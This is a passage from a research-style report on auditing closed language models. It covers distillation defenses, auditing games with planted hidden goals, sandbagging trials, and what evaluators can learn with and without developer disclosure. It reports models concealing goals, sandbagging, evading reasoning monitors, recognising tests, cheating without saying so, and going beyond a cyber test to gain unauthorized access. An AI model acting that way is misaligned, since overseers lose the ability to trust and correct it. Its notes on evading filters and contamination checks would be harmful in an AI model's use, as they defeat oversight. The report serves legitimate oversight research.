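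An output filter blocks recited text after the model has written it. Developers use such filters to avoid copyright and privacy complaints, but a filter that looks for exact matches is easy to evade. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one that blocked every exact match, then recovered memorized text with small changes of style, such as writing the prompt in capital letters. An investigator can do the same and ignore capitalization when comparing the output with the original.

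Rewriting the training text is harder to undo. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as that of an encyclopedia, and found that this made pretraining about three times as fast on a noisy dataset. Developers therefore have a good reason to rewrite text even when they aren't trying to conceal its source. But a model trained only on the new version may never reproduce the original, and a membership test on the original wording may find nothing.

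Training a model to give its own name likewise corrects a mistake that confuses users, while removing a possible clue to its teacher.

### Answers that make poor training data

Some researchers have tried to make a model's answers less useful to a student. Antidistillation sampling changes the probability of each token as the teacher writes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

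new probability = exp(log *p* ÷ τ + λΔ) ÷ *Z*

where *p* is the teacher's original probability, τ is the temperature, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Δ estimates how much the token would harm a student, based on a small stand-in model, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are about 0.48 and 0.52, so the teacher now picks its second choice slightly more often than its first.

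The method also gives ordinary users worse answers. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), it lowers the student's accuracy on grade-school math by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. If both are relative drops, a teacher that used to solve 90 of 100 problems would solve 72, which few customers would accept. The protection also may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested students trained on answers altered at three strengths and concluded that the defenses break easily after reinforcement learning.

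Two other proposals try to avoid this drawback. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instructs the teacher to change its style while solving the problem correctly. In one version, the teacher first analyzes an unrelated subject, such as marine biology, and then discards the analysis. A student that picked up this habit would be easy to recognize, so the defense might accidentally help an investigator.

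*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) leaves each user's answers statistically unchanged but links the randomness across accounts, so that many accounts asking similar questions learn less than they should. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask the same question and any two answers have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average, the answers are worth only

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10 independent ones

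A research team that spread its queries over several accounts would have the same problem. If it treated the answers as independent, its p-values would be too small.

Antidistillation sampling would also disrupt any membership test that estimates probabilities by sampling, because the test would measure the altered probabilities.

### Account checks and Anthropic's estimate

Developers also look for suspicious accounts. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of a distillation attack as very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content valuable for training.

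A membership test can resemble distillation in the volume and repetition of its requests. WPMIA, which samples a text one word at a time, needed about 237,000 nearly identical requests per model, more than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programs, because distillers often used them to set up fraudulent accounts. Independent researchers are likely to depend on the same programs.

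In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can only count extraction it detects, so the count would also fall if some distillers had learned to evade detection. The count is also weak evidence about the extraction of ordinary answers, which are useful for training even without the reasoning.

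Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses. A researcher might, for example, change one message and keep the reasoning to see which one determines the answer. This now fails for everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models it fails only for accounts created since August 31, 2026, so two investigators could get different results from the same model depending on when they opened their accounts.

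### Measures that conceal

A developer could hide benchmark contamination by rewording the questions before training on them. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024), Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues used another model to do this. The trained model's scores rose substantially, and the detection methods they tried found nothing. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded or translated questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on several benchmarks. They also found that such questions got past the text searches developers use to remove benchmarks from their own data. Reworded questions can therefore enter training data by accident, so finding them would not prove an intent to cheat.

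The evasion isn't always complete. In experiments by Shihab and colleagues, paraphrased questions left a signal about 70% as strong as exact copies did. By their formula, this raises the smallest leak that an audit of a 500-question benchmark could reliably detect from 11% to 16% of the questions. ConStat, which Dekoninck and Müller developed with a colleague after their evasion experiment, doesn't depend on how the leaked questions are worded.

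Concealment can also affect the model's answers directly. According to Willison (2026), the silent safeguards Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 would have changed prompts, the model's internal activity or a small set of added weights. A researcher asking about frontier AI development would have measured a deliberately weakened model and attributed the result to its training, although deceiving auditors was not the safeguards' stated purpose. Anthropic later said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible (Willison, 2026).

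### Models that change behind a fixed name

A provider may update a model, compress its weights or change its system prompt without changing the name that customers use. These changes can ruin an experiment that lasts several weeks, even if the provider doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a way to detect such changes from text alone. The investigator sends the same prompts on two dates, samples several answers to each, and scores how similar pairs of answers are. The test statistic is

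difference = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the averages are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, the difference is 0.10. The investigator then shuffles the dates 999 times and recalculates the difference each time. If 3 of the shuffles give a difference of at least 0.10, the p-value is 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.004.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected a change 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues also compared 31 commercial services running Llama models against Meta's released weights, and 11 gave measurably different answers. A closed model has no public weights to compare with, so the investigator needs answers saved from before the change. Someone who tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Even a real alarm doesn't show what changed, since a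 new system prompt could trigger it as easily as new weights.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The effect on a measurement depends on how often the model recognizes the test:

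measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

where *a* is the share of attempts in which it does. With the shortcut rates given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 (7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark and 34% otherwise), an investigator whose prompts the model recognized half the time would measure about 20%. An outsider usually can't estimate *a*, since the clearest signs of recognition are in the hidden reasoning. Prompts copied from real use should help, but a series of slightly different versions of one request may itself look like a test.

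### Proposals for protected research access

Companies' terms of use commonly forbid reverse engineering, automated collection of outputs, or bypassing safeguards. Much of the research described so far involves at least one of these. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers or an appeals process would settle disputes over suspensions. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep because a distiller can claim to be a researcher, and their traffic may look the same at first.

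Efforts to protect outside researchers' access to models have made limited progress. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a legal exemption for research on generative AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans rather than the copyright law in question. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results. But this access is for studying severe risks, such as help with building weapons, and the companies set the criteria for who qualifies. A researcher who wants to know whether a model was trained on pirated books or a rival model's answers would probably have to keep using an ordinary account.

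## Trials in which the hidden training was known

Outsiders can rarely check what they infer about a closed model's post-training. One exception is the document reconstructed from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic confirmed. In the study of 335 contamination verdicts, the researchers could mark each verdict right or wrong because they knew what the models had trained on. To test inferences about post-training, researchers usually train a model to have a particular goal, habit or piece of knowledge, then ask people or programs that haven't been told what it is to find it.

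### How an auditing game works

Researchers call such a trial an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and often to deny it when a user asks. Investigators then try to identify the behavior with a set of tools and a time limit. The organizers can vary the tools to measure how much each kind of access helps.

Black-box tools use the model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or change its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In these studies, "black-box" often covers more than sending messages and reading replies. It can include two techniques that ordinary chat products don't offer: prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, and persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message.

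### Anthropic's 2025 game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during preference tuning, and to conceal this goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages, which they repeated on Llama 3.3 70B:

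1. Train the model on invented documents about roughly 50 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. Train it to exploit most of these biases in its answers. Marks and colleagues used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the replication used DPO.
3. Train it to withstand questions about its goal.

Both groups left five biases out of the second stage. The replica also exploited those five more often afterward, although no example had rewarded them, which suggests that it had learned a general goal. According to one of the invented biases, reward models give very low scores to answers that reveal flaws in the training, so secrecy became part of that goal.

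Four human teams investigated the original model, and three of them found the hidden goal, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*.

The model's behavior alone gave only partial clues. Anyone could notice odd habits in its ordinary answers, but not what the habits had in common. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that direct questioning never revealed the goal under realistic conditions. Persona sampling revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to complete a description of an assistant's strange behavior did so in 11.4%. At that rate, 20 samples would give an investigator a 91% chance of seeing at least one leak:

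1 − 0.886²⁰ ≈ 0.91

But the replication's example of such a description already mentions one of the odd habits, so an investigator would have to notice the habit first. On the replica, both techniques revealed almost nothing after the third stage of training.

The invented documents in the training data attribute the habits to reward models, so an investigator who searched the data for one habit could find the explanation for all of them.

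The replica's activations contained a similar clue. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits activations into separate features, and found one feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the invented documents. But they already knew about the hidden training, and the feature also responds to chemistry and technology, so they were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

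An AI agent can replay an auditing game without remembering the answer, which a person can't do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs, and 42% of the time when another layer of the system pooled many runs. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to its success. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

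Pooling helped because single runs tended to get stuck on an early idea. If the runs were independent, four would give a 43% chance that at least one was right. With many runs, recognizing the right answer among the wrong ones may therefore be harder than producing it.

### Whether black-box tools have caught up

Black-box tools did better in several later trials. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. The secret was a word the model gave hints about, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. Prefilling and persona sampling had success rates above 90% for the instruction and the gender, but worked much less well for the word. White-box tools also helped with the instruction and the gender, though less. The investigator, a small language model, was told what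 kind of secret to look for. Random guessing would also get the gender right half the time.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results for the secret word. The researchers had trained that model without unrelated conversations, which left an unusually clear trace in its activations. They then added ten times as much ordinary chat to the data to avoid this.

The broadest comparison is AuditBench, which has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

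| Black-box tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |

The second model made such a difference partly because the agent often did not use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion (giving the model text to continue without the usual chat formatting), the agent never used it.

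The three best black-box tools outperformed every white-box tool. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which changed the activations to make the model more honest, often produced false confessions, which wasted the agent's time.

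The black-box gains also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior. They trained half of the models on invented documents about the behavior and half on example conversations. With the second model's help, text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups were the same size and the overall rate was 58.0%, the rate on the two groups trained on conversations must have averaged only about 31%.

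Some white-box tools may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some were also trained to explain the real rule, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain at all. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

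When the explanations were true, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box tool. When they were false or absent, tools that measured how strongly each detail of the input affected the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add for an ideal investigator:

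gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* ÷ 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool's output provides about a new decision, beyond the model's answers and explanations. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points, and if *I* is zero, the tool cannot help.

*Pando* therefore suggests that black-box methods work best when a model's own words are accurate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted medical biases concerning race, gender or age. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, which many closed products hide, the more often a black-box investigator identified it (correlation 0.79).

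Black-box tools now do as well as white-box tools in most of these comparisons, but investigators who have the weights may still do better than outsiders because they can use both kinds. The three best tools in AuditBench all require control over the chat format, which closed products rarely allow. For an ordinary customer, the most relevant figure is probably the 35.5% for chat alone.

AuditBench also did not test searching the training data, which can find behaviors that questioning misses. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models to favor one politician, but only in conversations with users whose extreme views would benefit that politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of those conversations and almost never elsewhere. Investigators using five black-box techniques found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the behavior. When they instead knew the politician's name, direct questions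 revealed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models. A language model that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples, though less precisely when the examples were rare.

### False alarms on clean models

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behavior, so the results can't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Even a winning run could include nine wrong guesses. (Some of these might describe real habits of the original Llama model, which the researchers did not remove.)

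*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models, and the investigators did badly. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. The investigators had 160 person-hours to examine five models, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
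|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

Without training access, the investigators classified only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. With training access, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed their verdict on Oak. Five models are too few to estimate error rates. To make the task hard, the opposing team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, and had given two of the clean models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

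Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But this training sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The investigators ran out of time to try it on every model. Later analysis suggested that it would have exposed the model Oak.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had much better results with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and two had not. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

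The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their behavior, so the trial doesn't show whether the same audit would catch a model that was. Even the clean versions behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so an investigator who compared them only with that model might have accused them too.

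A reported false positive rate of zero can also be misleading. Lamerton and Roger applied their five techniques to Qwen models without the planted loyalty and found no false detections, but only after checking every flagged reply against a definition of the loyalty, which a real investigator would not have. They also tried an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger. In 20 audits of each model, the smallest model without the loyalty gave loyal-looking replies 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the version trained to have it.

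An investigator's instructions can also encourage false alarms. The prompt in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allows an AI investigator to answer that a model has no hidden behavior, but also instructs it to name the most likely hidden behavior "even if the evidence is weak".

### Planted and natural behaviors

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that develops during a commercial model's training. Researchers usually plant it by training the model briefly on a narrow subject, which can leave a clear trace in the activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally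 often.

White-box tools often had more difficulty detecting the quirks when the researchers had worked them into the model's original preference-tuning data, as might happen in a commercial model. They generally had much more difficulty with student models distilled from the quirky models. White-box success rates from earlier trials may therefore be too high. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether the benefits of these tools carry over to natural behaviors.

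Other features of the trials make planted behaviors *harder* to find than natural ones. Before being trained not to confess, AuditBench models trained on documents revealed their behavior in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so in response to about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger of two kinds of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. Many natural habits have had no such training. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, while their models had learned to underperform directly.

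Investigators of a commercial model usually know less than the players of these games, who knew that some models had a hidden behavior and sometimes knew what kind. A commercial model may have many unusual behaviors or none worth reporting. It may also be better at recognizing a test than the models in most of these trials, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. But a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably improve on the AuditBench results.

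Most of the trials also tested whether what a model had learned could be identified, not how it had learned it. For example, the AuditBench agent succeeded if it named flattery, whether the model had learned it from documents or conversations, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the agent could tell these training methods apart.

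## Whether inference can replace disclosure in evaluations

Independent evaluators test models so that governments, customers and the public don't have to rely on the developer's own claims. To interpret the results, evaluators need to know how the developer trained the model and runs the product, so they must either infer these facts or get them from the developer.

### What an evaluator needs to know

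The table lists four facts that can change the meaning of a result.

| Fact | What outsiders can infer now | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer trained the model on the test or close copies of it | Recited answers can prove exposure to some questions. Statistical tests were right in only 60% of cases with a known answer. | A search of all the training data, including practice problems, for the questions and rewordings of them |
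| Whether it trained the model against the monitor or measure in use | Almost nothing. Reasoning about graders suggests that they mattered in training, but not what they penalized. | A record of what each grader could see and what it rewarded |
| Which safeguards come from training and which act at run time | Stop codes and differences between products reveal some filters. | A list of the filters and the users they cover, and access to the model without them |
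| Whether the tested model is the deployed one | Comparing answers can reveal a difference if the evaluator can query both. | Exact identifiers for the weights, system prompt and settings |

A monitor is a program that looks for signs of misbehavior, often by reading the model's written reasoning. If the developer penalizes reasoning that the monitor flags, the model may learn to misbehave without showing it in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat on coding tasks without mentioning it. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalized that reasoning during training.

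Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, according to thezvi's commentary in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Customers could hardly have discovered this from a model's answers, because they contain no record of what the graders saw during training.

Evaluators also need to know which safeguards were active during a test. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the test ran without the cybersecurity filters used on Anthropic's general-release models. This setup works for studying what the model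 learned in training, but the results probably overstate how often customers of the filtered product would see such behavior.

A filter may also cover only some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic released its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run the filters on contractors' chats until April 2026. Someone testing the public product during those eleven months would have found working filters, and the gap became public because Anthropic disclosed it.

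The tested model may not be the one that customers get. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The version it released was different, and LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Anyone could compare the two versions' answers because Meta had published the released version's weights, but an evaluator of a closed model may have access to only one version.

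### The argument that outside access is not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that auditors who can only query a system may get misleading results and can't study its parts separately, for example by testing a model without its filters. They recommend two further kinds of access:

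- **White-box access** lets auditors examine the weights and activations, use them to design stronger attacks, and fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the training methods, code, data, deployment details and results of internal tests.

The argument for white-box access has become less clear-cut since then, because black-box tools did as well as white-box tools in most of the recent auditing games. The argument for outside-the-box access is stronger, because such access lets evaluators answer all four questions in the table directly. A model's weights don't record what a grader saw or which customers a filter covers.

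An October 2026 review shows how much internal documents can change an evaluator's view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

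Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Testing Claude could not have revealed this, because Anthropic runs the monitoring around its models and an outside user cannot see what it catches or misses.

The review was limited because METR relied only on Anthropic's document and did not check the underlying records. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it did neither.

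Even direct testing can leave evaluators unable to explain a model's behavior. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the UK incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. Good behavior in the test is consistent with both. It would help to know how training changed between the models, particularly whether Anthropic had trained the newer ones on similar scenarios.

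### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

METR reports what developers gave it for each review, so readers can judge how much its conclusions depended on that information. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about the model because testing alone could not confirm some of the evaluation's assumptions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and interviews.

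In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages that were missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) still expressed concern that the model's awareness of being tested weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

Extra access can also lead to disagreement. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers had non-public material as well as the report.

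METR's own tests have become less conclusive as models have improved. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model's progress to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this.

To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic provided, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had API access with visible reasoning for ten business days, but it ran only a few of its own tests. An evaluator who relies on a developer's benchmark scores also relies on the developer to have checked for contamination.

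Access expanded in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

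In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of the October assessment have to trust METR's judgment much more, especially since METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

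### Checking what developers disclose

Disclosure also has weaknesses. The developer chooses what to reveal and may be mistaken, and even an accurate statement can leave out something important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

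METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction could affect a judgment about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

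A developer can also make an honest mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that should have been included. It noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The request for records therefore helped uncover the mistake before METR had drawn any conclusions from them.

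None of these corrections came from studying model outputs. Inference is more useful when a disclosure makes a specific claim about what a model learned or how it behaves. For example, Perplexity found no remaining censorship in its modified DeepSeek model, but outside researchers found that the refusals returned when they compressed the weights. If a developer says it never trained on a particular unpublished document, one long passage recited by the model is enough to disprove the claim. But a developer that discloses only "public web text" has ruled out very little, so there is almost nothing to check.

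Inference can also suggest which questions to ask developers. Zarzecki and colleagues tested smaller models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data is not fully public, for signs of training on three benchmarks. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3 for the training questions of GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark. The researchers inferred that Google had probably not trained Gemma 3 on those questions, but this evidence is weak because the method had flagged none of the seven models known to have been trained on a medical benchmark. The flags for the other families are a reason to ask Alibaba and Meta about GSM8K, though developers are generally free to train on its training questions.

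A small disclosure can make inference much more reliable. LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pile because some of the Pile's texts had been randomly withheld from training. The developer of a closed model could also randomly withhold some texts from each of its datasets, then publish samples of the withheld and included texts. Outsiders could use these samples to measure a test's error rates on that model without seeing the rest of the data. They would still have to trust the developer about which texts were withheld.

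### Proving what a model was trained on

Some researchers want to replace this trust with proof. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a way for a developer to convince a verifier that particular data produced a model:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them.
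2. The developer commits to these records with a cryptographic fingerprint, which would no longer match if anyone changed them.
3. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training for each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy.
4. The verifier also checks whether each saved copy predicts the most recent data unusually well, since models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen.

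Repeating only some of the intervals saves computing power but may miss a small deception. If a share *f* of the intervals has false records and the verifier repeats *k* of them at random, then

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the intervals have false records, repeating 60 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a developer could hide training on a few hundred benchmark questions in a single interval. If there were 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 would catch that one only about 6% of the time. The verifier could improve the odds by concentrating on intervals where the model's benchmark scores rose sharply.

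The verifier in this scheme sees the training data, which a developer may not allow. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. A large language model has many thousands of times as many weights and takes a great many steps to train.

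Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that the listed data produced the weights, so someone would still have to search the data for reworded test questions. The verifier would also need the developer's account of every training stage, because a proof that covers only pretraining would not reveal what happened in post-training, where a developer might penalize a model for reasoning that a monitor flags.

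### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Anthropic similarly said its redactions to METR's assessment were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers.

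These concerns are reasonable for a complete training recipe, but much less so for the facts in the table. A competitor would learn little from a statement that a benchmark was in the training data or that graders could see a model's reasoning. A developer can say whether a biological weapons filter was on during a test without explaining how to get around it. IBM's record in the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM isn't among the developers of the most capable models, and may have fewer secrets that rivals want.

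Developers also have a legal reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of sources could help copyright holders sue them. That isn't a good reason for the public to accept secrecy, because the list might reveal real violations. Evaluators usually don't need the list, because a developer can search its data for a benchmark and report the result without naming its sources.

Confidential access for evaluators is the usual compromise, but it only works if the public can trust the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research center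 it works from also hosts some AI company employees.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it is willing to criticize the company. The objection about authority still stands, because an evaluator that can lose access at any time may hesitate to publish a more damaging finding. A legal right of access would address this better than a voluntary agreement.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

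The European Union and California require developers to publish information about training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no legal force, but it measures what companies disclose.

| Source | What it asks for | Whether it covers post-training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" | Yes, for the data. The official template includes alignment and fine-tuning. |
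| California's AB 2013 | A "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of the system | Yes, for the data. The law counts "testing, validating, or fine tuning" as training. |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Voluntary disclosure of 100 items | In part, including safety measures added in post-training |

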